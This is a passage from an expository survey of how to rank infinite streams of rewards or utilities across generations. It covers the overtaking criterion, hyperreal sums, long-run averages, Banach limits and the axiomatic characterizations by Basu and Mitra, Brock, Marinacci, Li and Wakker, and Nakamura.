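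The mistake in Zame's proof concerns inner measure, the highest probability of any measurable set that fits inside a given set. He correctly proved that the pairs in which x ranks above y form a set with inner measure 0, as do the pairs in which y ranks above x. He concluded that the union of these two sets also has inner measure 0. But two non-measurable sets can each have inner measure 0 while their union has probability 1, as happens in the counterexample.

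Zame's other theorems stand because he proves them by assuming that the ranking is measurable and deriving a contradiction. The probabilities of measurable sets do add up, so two sets with probability 0 can't combine into one with probability 1. This makes step 3 of the coin-flip proof sound.

In a correction for *Theoretical Economics*, which published Zame's article, Greinecker and Nielsen point out that the irregular part of their ranking is its strict preferences. The set of ties is measurable and has probability 0, but the set of strict preferences is as far from measurable as possible, with an inner measure of 0 and an outer measure of 1.

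For measurable preferences, Zame's claim is still correct. The overtaking criterion, for example, leaves almost all pairs of coin-flip streams unranked, because the running total of their differences swings arbitrarily far in both directions. This result is less damaging than it sounds because it assumes that both streams come from the same random process. If one coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, the first stream's lead almost surely grows without limit, and the overtaking criterion ranks it higher.

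### What a planner can do with such a ranking

The theorems of Diamond and of Basu and Mitra show that certain combinations of conditions are contradictory, so no ranking satisfies them, whatever consistent axioms we add to the standard ones. Undefinability is a different obstacle. Someone can endorse completeness, strong Pareto and finite anonymity without contradiction, but she can't define a ranking that satisfies all three.

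Lauwers cites the mathematician Hermann Weyl, who compared a non-constructive proof to news that a treasure exists without any word of where it is. Later work sometimes shows how to find the object. For example, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that certain functions map some point to itself. A well-known proof of the theorem doesn't show how to find that point, but mathematicians later devised algorithms that do. The results on irregular sets rule out a similar improvement to Svensson's proof.

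Suppose a planner nevertheless announces that she will follow one of Svensson's rankings but can't specify which. She can then derive only the preferences that all of them share. These are exactly the preferences of the grading principle, because for any two streams that it leaves unranked, one of Svensson's rankings places the first higher and another places the second higher. Her announcement therefore gives her no more guidance than the incomplete grading principle does.

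A computer program that reads two streams of zeros and ones can never safely report a strict preference under a ranking that satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity. Suppose it reports that x is better than y after reading N periods of each. It would report the same if x continued with zeros forever and y continued with N ones and then zeros. But x would then have at most N ones and y at least N, so the two conditions make y at least as good as x. Under the discounted sum, a program can often report a strict preference, as soon as one stream's lead exceeds the most that the remaining periods could add to the other.

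This difficulty also affects incomplete rankings with explicit definitions, such as the overtaking criterion. But a planner who has a formula for each stream can often work out what the overtaking criterion implies. The planner cannot work out how an unspecified extension ranks (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …), even with complete information about both streams.

The obstacle is much smaller for a planner who doesn't need to rank every possible stream. If she can list her options, she can go through the pairs in order. Whenever the grading principle and her previous decisions don't settle the order of a pair, she ranks the stream listed first higher, then adds whatever follows by transitivity. This defines a complete ranking of the listed streams without the axiom of choice, and the ranking satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity. But it is arbitrary, because listing the same options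 in a different order can reverse many of the preferences.

Lauwers objects to non-constructive rankings on principle. How to evaluate policies for the distant future is an ethical question, and he argues that only well-defined criteria can help answer it. A planner who agrees can keep at most two of completeness, anonymity and the Pareto condition. Lauwers would rather give up completeness, and he regards the pairs of streams left unranked as a consequence of taking an unbiased position.

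## The overtaking criterion and what it leaves unranked

Economists who give up completeness usually compare two streams by their totals over longer and longer horizons. The best-known ranking of this kind is the overtaking criterion, which Carl Christian von Weizsäcker and Hiroshi Atsumi introduced in 1965 to study economic growth without discounting. David Gale added a weaker form in 1967.

### The formula and its variants

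For two streams x and y, let D(T) be x's lead after T periods:

D(T) = (x₁ − y₁) + (x₂ − y₂) + … + (x_T − y_T)

The overtaking criterion ranks x at least as high as y exactly when

lim inf D(T) ≥ 0 as T → ∞.

This means that for every positive number ε, D(T) stays above −ε from some date on. If x also leads by more than some fixed positive amount at infinitely many dates, x is strictly better. In the factory example, refitting gives (0, 2, 2, …) and leaving the factory alone gives (1, 1, 1, …). Refitting's cumulative lead is −1, 0, 1, 2, and so on, so an owner who uses the criterion refits.

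Crespo and colleagues compare two other common versions. Under von Weizsäcker's strict form, x is better than y if D(T) is above zero at every date after some point. Under Gale's catching-up form, x is at least as good as y if D(T) is zero or more at every date after some point. The three versions agree on most simple examples, but not all.

| x | y | Lead of x | Strict form | Catching-up form | Lower-limit form |
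|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 2, …) | (1, 1, 1, …) | 1, 2, 3, … | x better | x better | x better |
| (1, 0, 1, 0, …) | (0, 1, 0, 1, …) | 1, 0, 1, 0, … | Unranked | x better | x better |
| (1, 0, 0, 0, …) | (0, ½, ¼, ⅛, …) | 1, ½, ¼, ⅛, … | x better | x better | Tie |
| (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, …) | (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, …) | 1, −1, 1, −1, … | Unranked | Unranked | Unranked |

Both streams in the third row total 1, so the lower-limit form ranks them equal, as the ordinary sum does. The other two forms favour receiving the 1 at once, because the instalments received by any date add up to less than 1. This slight impatience is one reason to prefer the lower-limit form, which is what "overtaking criterion" means here unless otherwise stated.

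The criterion satisfies strong Pareto because if x is nowhere worse than y and is better by g in some period, x's lead is at least g from that period on. It also satisfies finite anonymity. If y is a finite rearrangement of x, both have the same total after the last moved period, so the lead stays at zero and the streams tie. Transitivity holds because x's lead over z is the sum of x's lead over y and y's lead over z. If each of these eventually stays above −ε, their sum eventually stays above −2ε.

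### The axioms behind the criterion

Strong Pareto and finite anonymity alone justify only the Suppes grading principle, which never trades a large gain in one period against a small loss in another. In 2007, Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra identified what a planner must add to these two axioms to compare streams by their totals. Their relation, which is smaller than overtaking, ranks x at least as high as y if, for some T, x's total over the first T periods is at least y's and x is no lower than y in any later period.

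The additional condition applies to any two streams that are identical from some date on. If one is at least as good as the other, it must remain so when the same amounts are added to both, even if the amounts differ from period to period. Lauwers reports the theorem that a preorder satisfies this invariance condition, strong Pareto and finite anonymity exactly when it keeps all the ties and strict preferences of Basu and Mitra's relation.

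Invariance leads to comparing streams by adding up their rewards, as a small example shows. By finite anonymity, (1, 0, 5, 5, …) ties with (0, 1, 5, 5, …). Adding 2 in period 1 and 1 in period 2 to both gives (3, 1, 5, 5, …) and (2, 2, 5, 5, …), which must also tie by invariance. Moving a unit of reward from one period to another therefore makes no difference, and the same argument works for any amount and any two periods. So streams with equal totals up to T and identical rewards afterwards must tie, and if the totals differ, strong Pareto ranks the stream with the larger total higher.

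Without invariance, strong Pareto and finite anonymity allow quite different priorities. Lauwers compares three streams that eventually pay 0.5 for ever. Stream x starts with 3,001 periods at 0.3, stream y with 2,000 periods at 0.2, and stream z with 1,000 periods at 0.1 followed by 1,000 at 0.3. Their total shortfalls from 0.5 are 600.2, 600 and 600, so Basu and Mitra's relation ties y with z and puts both above x. The grading principle ranks none of the three pairs. Hammond equity, a milder form of the condition that Serafin studied, holds that raising the reward in a worse-off period and lowering it in a better-off one, without reversing their order, never makes a stream worse. If the planner replaces invariance with Hammond equity, she must compare the lowest rewards first, which ranks x above y and y above z.

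Basu and Mitra's relation still leaves some one-sided comparisons open. In an example from Crespo and colleagues, x = (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, …) and y = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, …). The total lead of x over y is 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, and so on, growing without limit. But y is higher in every third period, so there is no date after which x is always at least as high as y, as the relation requires. To rank x higher, the planner needs a consistency condition that extends rankings over finite horizons to the infinite streams.

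*An Axiomatic Basis for the Ramsey-Weizsacker Overtaking Criterion* (Brock 1970) uses such a condition. It shortens both streams by replacing all rewards after a cut-off date with 0. One stream is better than the other exactly when its shortened version is better for every cut-off after some date. Brock's other conditions apply only to the shortened streams. The ranking of these streams must be complete and continuous, and how it trades off some periods against each other must not depend on the rewards in the remaining periods. By a theorem of Gérard Debreu, such a ranking adds up a score for each period, as long as at least three periods matter.

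Brock derives addition from independence between periods, whereas Basu and Mitra derive it from invariance. Brock's conditions are weaker in one respect: they allow the scoring function to differ between periods, so on their own they are compatible with discounting. Finite anonymity rules this out because it requires that swapping the rewards of two periods never change the total, which holds only if both periods use the same function, apart from a constant that cancels. But that function could still be the square root of the reward, under which (4, 0, 0, …) ties with (1, 1, 0, …). Invariance excludes the square root and leaves only the reward itself.

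The exact consistency condition determines which version of overtaking results. Jonsson (2020), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, assumes only that x is at least as good as y if x's shortened version is strictly better than y's at every late enough cut-off. This condition does not apply to (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …), whose shortened versions tie at every even date. Jonsson notes that the overtaking criterion satisfies a stronger condition, under which x is at least as good as y if its shortened version is no worse than y's at every late enough cut-off. Asheim and Tungodden (2004), in *Resolving distributional conflicts between generations*, used conditions of this kind to derive both utilitarian rankings and rankings that give priority to the worst-off, so consistency alone does not support adding up rewards.

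But consistency makes the order of the periods matter. Suppose x = (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, …) and y = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, …) again, and both streams are relisted in the same new order, so that each period in which x is better comes before two in which y is better. The lead of x is now 1, 0, −1, 0, −1, −2, and so on. So y overtakes x, although nobody's reward has changed. Such a relisting never affects Basu and Mitra's relation, which depends only on whether x has the larger total over some finite set of periods and is no lower in any other period. Time gives a natural order to generations or to a single agent's rewards. But if the numbers are the utilities of people in an infinite population with no natural order, the overtaking criterion lacks the order it needs to compare them.

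### Delay, alternation and vanishing gains

Jonsson uses a choice between a prompt stream and a delayed one to show that the overtaking criterion leaves some streams unranked. The prompt stream is (2, 0, 2, 0, …). The delayed stream, (c, 2, 0, 2, 0, …), gives c in period 1 and then the same rewards as the prompt stream, one period later. The prompt stream's lead in total reward alternates forever between 2 − c and −c. The criterion therefore favours the prompt stream if c ≤ 0 and the delayed one if c ≥ 2, but does not rank them if 0 < c < 2.

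Setting c to 1 and subtracting 1 from the first reward of both streams gives (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, …) and (0, 2, 0, 2, …), the last pair in the table. The first stream's lead alternates between 1 and −1, so the lower limit is −1 whichever stream's lead is measured. An agent choosing between the two has no optimal policy under the criterion, which is why Jonsson calls it "overselective".

The criterion may seem to rank too many pairs of streams. It ranks (1, 0, 1, 0, …) strictly above (0, 1, 0, 1, …) because the first stream's lead in cumulative reward keeps returning to zero but never falls below it, even though the streams differ only by infinitely many swaps of neighbouring periods. It also ranks (½, ½, ½, …) strictly between them. These preferences depend on how finely the planner divides time. If she added up rewards over every two periods, the two alternating streams would both become (1,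 1, 1, …) and tie.

The strict form avoids this preference by leaving the pair unranked. The overtaking criterion cannot rank the pair as tied, as fixed-step anonymity requires. It is stationary, because a shared first reward only delays the sequence of leads by one period. By Dutta's result, the preference therefore comes more from stationarity than from the overtaking idea.

The overtaking criterion fails continuity even for simple streams. After T periods, the total reward from the constant stream (1/n, 1/n, 1/n, …) minus the total from (1, 0, 0, …) is T/n − 1. This difference is positive after more than n periods and grows without limit, so the constant stream ranks higher for every n. As n grows, the constant streams approach (0, 0, 0, …), measured by the largest gap in any period, but the ranking reverses in the limit because (0, 0, 0, …) ranks below (1, 0, 0, …).

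Under the overtaking criterion, a planner would give up a reward of 1 today to gain a billionth in every period. As with the small permanent losses discussed under Diamond's theorem, this follows from adding up endless rewards without discounting. The problem is more serious if the world might end, because the total gain exceeds the sacrifice only after a billion periods.

### Hyperreal sums

The overtaking criterion compares two streams without measuring how good either one is. In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) assigns each stream a value by adding up its rewards in the hyperreal numbers, an extension of the real numbers that contains infinite and infinitely small quantities. Marcus Pivato had explored this approach in a 2008 working paper.

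Infinite sequences of real numbers represent the hyperreal numbers, and two sequences represent the same number if they agree at a "large" set of positions. A free ultrafilter specifies which sets are large, and these sets follow the same rules as the decisive sets of horizons in Lauwers's complete ranking. Any set that leaves out only finitely many positions is large, and so is either the set of odd positions or the set of even positions, but not both.

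Ord defines the value of a stream as the hyperreal number that its running totals represent. The running totals of (1, 1, 1, …) are 1, 2, 3, and so on, and he calls the number they represent ω. It is larger than every real number, because for any real number, the totals exceed it at all but finitely many positions. Other streams have related values:

- (2, 2, 2, …) has running totals 2, 4, 6, … and value 2ω.
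- (0, 1, 1, …) has running totals 0, 1, 2, … and value ω − 1.
- A stream with ones only in periods 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on has the value √ω, rounded down, which is infinite but smaller than any positive real fraction of ω.
- (½, ¼, ⅛, …) has the value 1 − 1/2^ω, which falls short of 1 by an infinitely small amount.

Adding c to one period's reward raises the stream's value by c, and adding c to every period's reward raises it by cω. Strong Pareto therefore holds. Finite anonymity also holds, because a finite rearrangement changes only finitely many running totals.

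Some values depend on the choice of ultrafilter. For example, the values of (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, …) and (0, 2, 0, 2, …) differ by the number that 1, −1, 1, −1, … represents. This number is 1 if the set of odd positions is large, because the sequence then agrees with 1, 1, 1, … on a large set, and −1 if the set of even positions is large. Ord notes that if the continuum hypothesis holds, all free ultrafilters produce hyperreal numbers with the same structure. This doesn't settle the comparison, because the same sequence still represents 1 under some ultrafilters and −1 under others.

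Ord describes three responses. The most modest leaves such sums undefined. The boldest adopts one ultrafilter, which gives every stream a definite value. Ord takes a middle position, counting a claim as determinately true if it holds under all ultrafilters, determinately false if it holds under none, and indeterminate otherwise.

On the middle course, the ranking is exactly the strict form of overtaking. If x's lead is positive at all dates after some point, those dates form a large set under every ultrafilter, so x has the higher value under every ultrafilter. If x's lead is zero or negative at infinitely many dates, those dates form a large set under some ultrafilter, and x does not have the higher value under that one. So (1, 0, 1, 0, …) is determinately at least as good as (0, 1, 0, 1, …), but not determinately better. Ignoring infinitely small differences gives the lower-limit form,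 on which x is at least as good as y if, under every ultrafilter, x's value falls short of y's by at most an infinitely small amount.

Adopting a single ultrafilter extends the strict order to a complete one, but nobody can specify the ultrafilter, just as nobody can specify Lauwers's complete ranking. Ord calls the resulting order "arbitrary" and "ineffable". He also considers averaging over ultrafilters, on the intuition that half of them count the odd positions as large. The average difference between (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, …) and (0, 2, 0, 2, …) would then be zero. But he has no general definition of such an average and leaves the idea as a suggestion.

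Hyperreal values add little to the ranking itself, and Ord says that someone who only wants an ordering should probably use the overtaking criterion. He answers the charge that hyperreal sums are only "asymptotics in disguise" by pointing out that one could say the same of irrational numbers. Mathematicians could replace every statement about π with one about polygons with more and more sides, but treating π as a number makes the work much easier. Hyperreal values also measure how much better one stream is than another. Improving (0, 1, 1, …) to (1, 1, 1, …) adds 1, while improving (1, 1, 1, …) to (2, 2, 2, …) adds ω.

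Ord argues that values are needed to compare risky options too. This argument is weakened because, for many such options, a planner could instead apply the overtaking criterion to the expected reward in each period, as Jonsson does. The values also depend on the convention of adding up to ω. Stopping at ω/2 would also cover every finite period, but it would halve the value of (1, 1, 1, …). Ord suggests that ω might serve as a unit, much as people once chose a platinum rod to define the metre.

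### Whether incompleteness is a defect

*Sustainable Development* (2013) calls the overtaking criterion "seriously incomplete, failing to rank many reasonable paths", and finds that no alternative to discounting had matched discounting's clarity and ease of use. Jonsson's example supports the criticism of overtaking, because two machines that pay out in alternate years could produce its streams, and a planner who had to buy one could not use the criterion to choose between them.

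A planner might settle for any option that no other option beats. Jonsson reports that studies of optimal growth have often used this weaker standard, under which both (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, …) and (0, 2, 0, 2, …) are acceptable. The standard works for a single choice but can go wrong over several. Raising the first reward of (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, …) to 1.5 makes that stream better, but its cumulative lead over (0, 2, 0, 2, …) then alternates between 1.5 and −0.5, so the two remain unranked. A planner who holds the improved stream could exchange it for (0, 2, 0, 2, …), and then exchange that for (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, …). Neither exchange gives her a stream ranked below the one she held, but she ends up 0.5 worse off than she began. To avoid this, she has to remember which options she has given up and refuse anything worse than those.

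The same example shows that being unranked is different from being tied. If (0, 2, 0, 2, …) tied with (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, …), any improvement to one of them would break the tie.

Lauwers thinks that a planner should start from an incomplete ranking to leave as many options open as possible. There is a good case for this when the stream with the higher running total keeps changing, because impartial considerations can then support opposite rankings. For example, swapping periods 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on turns (0, 2, 0, 2, …) into (2, 0, 2, 0, …), which is better than (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, …). Swapping periods 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on instead turns the original stream into (0, 0, 2, 0, 2, …), which is worse than (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, …). A planner who regards either set of swaps as irrelevant must therefore rank (0, 2, 0, 2, …) against (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, …), but which she ranks higher depends on which set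 she chooses. The overtaking criterion treats neither set as irrelevant and leaves the pair unranked.

Instead of leaving two streams unranked, the planner could declare a tie. If she compares the prompt and delayed streams at all, other principles that the overtaking criterion satisfies require her to do so. Let u be the prompt stream (2, 0, 2, 0, …), so that the delayed stream is (c, u). Suppose that a ranking is stationary and satisfies Basu and Mitra's three conditions.

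1. If u is at least as good as (c, u), then by stationarity (c, u) is at least as good as (c, c, u). By transitivity, u is at least as good as (c, c, u).
2. The stream u is the same as (2, 0, u), so it differs from (c, c, u) only in the first two periods. Their totals over those periods are 2 and 2c, so c can be at most 1.
3. The same reasoning with the preferences reversed shows that if (c, u) is at least as good as u, then c is at least 1.
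4. If c is exactly 1, then (c, c, u) ties with u. Whichever stream is at least as good as the other, step 1 or its reverse then makes the two equally good.

So any such ranking that compares the streams favours the prompt one when c is below 1 and the delayed one when c is above 1, and ties them when c equals 1. Jonsson cites a more general result from his work with Mark Voorneveld, in which the dividing line is the stream's average reward. The overtaking criterion ranks the streams only at the extremes, when c is 0 or 2. Leaving them unranked in between is hard to defend as neutral, because a planner who accepts the criterion's principles can rank them in only one way. Average overtaking ranks them that way, using an explicit rule and no ultrafilter.

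Average overtaking, like overtaking, still leaves almost all pairs of coin-flip streams unranked, because the running average of the leads also swings ever more widely. Any explicit ranking that satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity will have some gaps, because the results of Zame and Lauwers rule out a complete one, but a critic who accepts both conditions can fairly ask for a ranking with fewer gaps than the overtaking criterion.

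## The long-run average and what it ignores

The overtaking criterion leaves many streams unranked because the lead in running totals can keep changing sides. Dividing each running total by the number of periods closes many of these gaps. After T periods, the mean reward of a stream x is

(x₁ + x₂ + … + x_T)/T.

If this running average approaches a single number as T grows, that number is the stream's long-run average, or Cesàro average. Overtaking cannot rank the prompt stream (2, 0, 2, 0, …) against the delayed stream (c, 2, 0, 2, 0, …) when c is between 0 and 2. Both streams have a long-run average of 1 whatever c is, so a planner who ranks streams by this average treats them as equally good.

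### What the average gets right

Every stream with a long-run average has a score, so among these streams the ranking is complete. It also meets several of the other demands:

- Finite anonymity: a finite rearrangement leaves the running total unchanged after the last moved period, so the average stays the same.
- Sup-norm continuity: if two streams never differ by more than ε in any period, their averages differ by at most ε.
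- Uniform Pareto: raising every reward by at least 0.1 raises the average by at least 0.1.
- Stationarity: a shared first reward has no effect on either average.

The long-run average satisfies fixed-step anonymity. For example, (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …) both average ½. It does not satisfy full anonymity, because (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, …) rearranges the same rewards but averages ⅓. Asheim and colleagues' impossibility theorem for stationary, anonymous ranking functions does not apply to the long-run average. The theorem assumes that lowering the first reward of a constant stream lowers the stream's score, but this change does not affect the average.

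The long-run average is also robust to errors in the rewards. Independent errors that average zero eventually overwhelm the running totals that overtaking compares, but they almost surely have no effect on the long-run average. For the same reason, almost every stream of fair coin flips averages ½, so the average ranks almost all pairs of such streams as equal, whereas overtaking does not rank them.

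Overtaking agrees with the long-run average whenever two streams have different averages. If x averages 0.1 more than y, its lead in total reward after T periods is roughly T/10, which grows without limit, so overtaking also ranks x higher. The two rules disagree only about streams with equal averages, where overtaking may rank one stream strictly higher or not rank them at all.

### Improvements that the average ignores

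A reward of a million in period 1 adds 1,000,000/T to the average over the first T periods, and this amount shrinks to zero as T grows. The stream (1,000,000, 0, 0, …) therefore ties with (0, 0, 0, …). Any gain limited to finitely many periods also leaves the long-run average unchanged, so strong Pareto fails.

Some gains that continue forever also leave the long-run average unchanged. A stream with ones in periods 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and zeros elsewhere, has 1,000 ones in its first million periods, an average of 0.001. The average tends to zero over longer spans because the ones become sparser. The stream therefore has the same long-run average as (0, 0, 0, …), even though its total gain over that stream is infinite.

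The long-run average violates weak Pareto because gains can shrink toward zero. The stream (1, ½, ⅓, ¼, …) is better than (0, 0, 0, …) in every period, and its total grows without limit. But that total is only about 14.4 after a million periods, and the long-run average is zero, the same as for the stream of zeros. Marinacci (1998), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Complete Patience and Time Invariance*, mentions rewards that shrink far more slowly, as 1/log t. Starting from period 2, these add up to about 78,600 over the first million periods, but their average still falls to zero.

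One condition covers all these cases. Suppose x is never worse than y and exceeds it by at most M in any period. If a share p of the first T periods gain more than ε, the average gain over all T periods is at least εp and at most ε + Mp. So the improvement adds nothing to the long-run average exactly when, for every positive ε, the share of periods that gain more than ε shrinks to zero as T grows.

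The long-run average ignores important differences between plans in both classic problems of the early literature. In Gale's example of a cake divided among infinitely many generations, the slices must shrink to nothing. If utility depends continuously on the size of a slice, the long-run average of every plan is the utility of eating nothing, so throwing the cake away counts as being as good as any division. In Ramsey's saving problem, every plan that approaches Bliss has Bliss as its average. The average therefore cannot distinguish a total shortfall of 4 from a total shortfall of 8, which is the comparison Ramsey designed his method to make.

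### Diamond's streams

In the proof of Diamond's theorem, the stream y is the stream x with its first reward raised from 0 to 1. As given earlier, each block of x is about as long as all the earlier blocks together, so the running average keeps moving between about 0.41 and 0.5. The proof still works if we repeat the block with step ½ twice, the block with step ¼ four times, and so on. Each complete block averages ½, and the unfinished block becomes a negligible part of the stream so far, so x now has a long-run average of ½.

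The running total of y is always 1 higher than that of x, so y also averages ½. Strong Pareto requires y to rank above x, while continuity requires x to be at least as good as y. The average avoids the contradiction by violating Strong Pareto and ranking the two streams equally. It still ranks x above y − δ, the stream y with every reward lowered by δ, because y − δ averages ½ − δ. The gap between these averages shrinks with δ and becomes a tie at δ = 0, whereas overtaking ranks x above y − δ for every δ > 0 but below y at δ = 0.

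### Streams without an average

Many bounded streams have no long-run average. Take alternating blocks of ones and zeros with lengths 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on:

(1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, …)

After 3, 15 and 63 periods the running average is exactly ⅓. After 7 and 31 periods it is about 0.71 and 0.68, and at the ends of later blocks of ones it approaches ⅔. The average never converges, because each block is slightly longer than all the earlier ones combined. Marinacci gives a nearly identical example and shows that the swings can be much larger. If the block lengths are N, N², N³ and so on, the running average keeps moving between 1/(N + 1) and N/(N + 1), which for N = 99 is between about 1 per cent and 99 per cent.

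Discounting less and less does not help, because it leads back to the long-run average. Multiplying the discounted sum by 1 − β, where β is the discount factor, gives a weighted average of the rewards, so a constant stream of c scores c. Georg Frobenius proved in 1880 that if a bounded stream has a long-run average, this weighted average approaches it as β approaches 1. J. E. Littlewood proved the converse, so if a bounded stream has no long-run average, the weighted average does not converge either.

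Nakamura proves that adding two bounded streams that have a long-run average, multiplying one by a constant, or taking a limit of such streams in the sup norm always gives another bounded stream with an average. But some bounded streams have no average, so a planner who wants to rank all bounded streams has to extend the rule.

### Lower limits and Banach limits

A common extension scores each stream by the lower limit of its running average, which always exists for bounded rewards. The stream with doubling blocks then scores ⅓. This rule has an explicit formula, is still complete, continuous and finitely anonymous, and satisfies uniform Pareto. But it is pessimistic. Swapping the ones and zeros in the doubling blocks gives another stream that scores ⅓, although the two streams add up to (1, 1, 1, …), which scores 1. The upper limit would give each of them ⅔.

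Marinacci objected that nobody had derived the lower limit from principles about preference, and he looked for principles that would do so. He assumed that the ranking is complete and continuous, that it never falls when rewards rise, and that the planner likes smoothing, meaning that if two streams are equally good, a period-by-period mixture of them is at least as good as either. Reversing this last assumption leads to upper limits instead of lower ones. He then examined several ways to express patience.

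The table shows the resulting rules applied to (1, 0, 1, 0, …), the doubling blocks, and a stream of ones interrupted by runs of k zeros starting at period 2ᵏ. The runs grow without limit, but their share of all periods shrinks to zero, so this last stream has a long-run average of 1.

| Rule | Distinctive principle | (1, 0, 1, 0, …) | Rare runs of zeros | Doubling blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit of the rewards themselves | No rearrangement matters | 0 | 0 | 0 |
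| Average of the worst stretch, as stretches grow longer | Finitely many periods do not matter | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Polya Index | Rearrangements that keep each reward's share of periods do not matter | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| Lower limit of the running average | None identified | ½ | 1 | ⅓ |

The first principle is full anonymity, which Marinacci calls "naive" because it ignores how often rewards occur.

The Polya Index averages only the last part of each horizon, such as the final 1 per cent of the first T periods. It takes the lower limit of this average as T grows, and then lets the percentage shrink to zero. For the doubling blocks, when the horizon ends at the end of a block of zeros, its final 1 per cent contains only zeros, so the index is 0. The index equals the long-run average whenever that average exists, so Marinacci's axioms for the index, which include a technical regularity condition, also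 justify ranking by the average in those cases. Marinacci could not find an additional axiom that leads from the Polya Index to the more common lower limit of the average over all T periods.

Both rules violate additivity, which requires that adding the same stream to two others leave their ranking unchanged. Under the lower limit, the doubling blocks tie with (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, …). Exchanging the ones and zeros in the doubling blocks gives a third stream. Adding it to the doubling blocks gives (1, 1, 1, …), which scores 1, but adding it to (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, …) gives a stream that scores only ⅔.

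Banach limits restore additivity. A Banach limit assigns a number to every bounded stream. Adding two streams adds their numbers, and multiplying a stream by a constant multiplies its number by that constant. Dropping the first reward does not change the number, which always lies between the lower and upper limits of the rewards. For some streams, these conditions allow only one number. For example, dropping the first reward of (1, 0, 1, 0, …) gives (0, 1, 0, 1, …), so the two streams have the same number. They add up to (1, 1, 1, …), which has the number 1, so each must have ½.

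Marinacci's results imply that the lowest value a Banach limit can give a stream is the average of the stream's worst long stretch. Some Banach limit therefore gives 0 to the stream with rare runs of zeros, even though its share of ones approaches 100 per cent. A planner who wants to extend the long-run average must exclude such Banach limits.

### Axioms for the average

*A characterization of Cesàro average utility* (Pivato, 2022) and two later articles derive the long-run average from conditions on preferences. Marcus Pivato starts from outcomes rather than numerical rewards. The outcomes can form any connected metric space, meaning that distances between them are defined and the space does not split into separate pieces. Pivato determines when a preference over sequences of outcomes amounts to comparing the long-run averages of some continuous utility function.

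Li and Wakker (2024), in *A simple and general axiomatization of average utility maximization for infinite streams*, credit Pivato with the first such result for truly infinite sequences. They say he mainly considers sequences in which outcomes have limiting frequencies, which excludes the doubling blocks. His impartiality condition covers all reshuffles within a repeating cycle, and his rule violates strong Pareto.

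Li and Wakker avoid assuming continuity by starting with periodic streams, in which a finite block of outcomes repeats for ever. They assume that the ranking of these streams is complete and transitive, and add three conditions:

- Reshuffling the outcomes within the repeating block makes no difference.
- If two blocks of equal length share an outcome in the same position, replacing it in both with another shared outcome does not change their ranking.
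- Enough repetitions of any advantage, however small, make up for any given disadvantage within the cycle.

These conditions hold exactly when the planner ranks periodic streams by average utility. She can also use these streams to measure utility. She assigns the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between getting a third outcome in every period and getting an endless cycle of three best outcomes and one worst, the third outcome has a utility of ¾.

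Li and Wakker include other streams by cutting each one after n periods, repeating the part before the cut forever, and comparing the result with periodic streams as n grows. A stream has a finite average only if these repeated beginnings stay within bounds and do not keep rising above one level and falling below a lower one. The doubling blocks fail this test because their repeated beginnings are infinitely often better than a periodic stream that averages 0.6 and infinitely often worse than one that averages 0.4.

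A final condition compares streams through their repeated beginnings, the periodic streams made by repeating their first n rewards forever. It allows a strict preference between two streams only if two fixed periodic streams, one better than the other, fit between their repeated beginnings for every large enough n. This rules out a strict preference for (1, 0, 0, …) over (0, 0, 0, …), because the repeated beginnings of (1, 0, 0, …) average 1/n and eventually fall below any periodic stream with a positive average. Li and Wakker say that fairness is the main reason finitely many generations are negligible. The final condition seems more responsible, since fixed-step anonymity covers the same reshuffles of periodic streams as fairness and is compatible with strong Pareto.

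Nakamura works directly with numerical rewards. His first theorem concerns complete rankings of the bounded streams that have a long-run average. Such a ranking satisfies the following five axioms exactly when it ranks streams by that average:

- Uniform Pareto.
- Finite anonymity.
- Sup-norm continuity.
- One-generation additivity: adding the same amount to one period of both streams does not change their ranking.
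- Mean consistency: cut both streams after T periods and fill each remainder with the mean of the rewards before the cut. If the filled version of x is at least as good as that of y for every large enough T, then x is at least as good as y.

Finite anonymity and one-generation additivity together imply that moving a unit of reward from one period to another makes no difference. Levelling out the first T rewards therefore makes no difference either, so each filled stream ties with a constant stream at the mean of those rewards. Suppose x has a higher long-run average than y, and let x′ be x with every reward lowered by a fixed amount smaller than the difference. For large T, the filled version of x′ still ranks above that of y, so by mean consistency x′ is at least as good as y. Uniform Pareto ranks x above x′, and so above y. If the averages are equal, adding any positive amount to every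 reward in x makes it strictly better than y, so by continuity x is at least as good as y. The same argument with x and y exchanged shows that they tie.

Nakamura argues that mean consistency does not assume the conclusion, even though it already uses means. Ranking streams by their greatest lower bound also satisfies it, so the condition does not produce the average by itself. The more usual consistency conditions, such as the one Brock used for overtaking, cut both streams at some point and give them the same rewards afterwards. These conditions do not suit a ranking that ignores finite differences, because the two altered streams would always tie and consistency would then force every pair of streams to tie.

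The theorem also characterises the same ranking with a second list of axioms. In this list, uniform Pareto and continuity are unchanged, anonymity and additivity apply only to periodic streams, and the part of each stream before the cut is repeated to fill the remainder.

For the larger domain of all bounded streams, Nakamura adds full additivity, under which the planner may add any stream to both sides of a comparison. With the first list of axioms, the ranking must then come from a linear score W that satisfies

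lower limit of the running average ≤ W(x) ≤ upper limit of the running average.

These scores are exactly the Banach limits that respect the running average in this way. The stream with rare runs of zeros must now score 1, but the stream of doubling blocks can still score anything from ⅓ to ⅔. The axioms therefore do not determine how that stream compares with (½, ½, ½, …).

With the second list, Nakamura derives bounds from the running average at every kth period, for any fixed k, and describes them as tighter. For bounded streams, however, the two pairs of bounds are the same. Stopping the sum fewer than k periods earlier or later changes the total by a limited amount, and that change divided by the number of periods, T, shrinks to zero as T grows.

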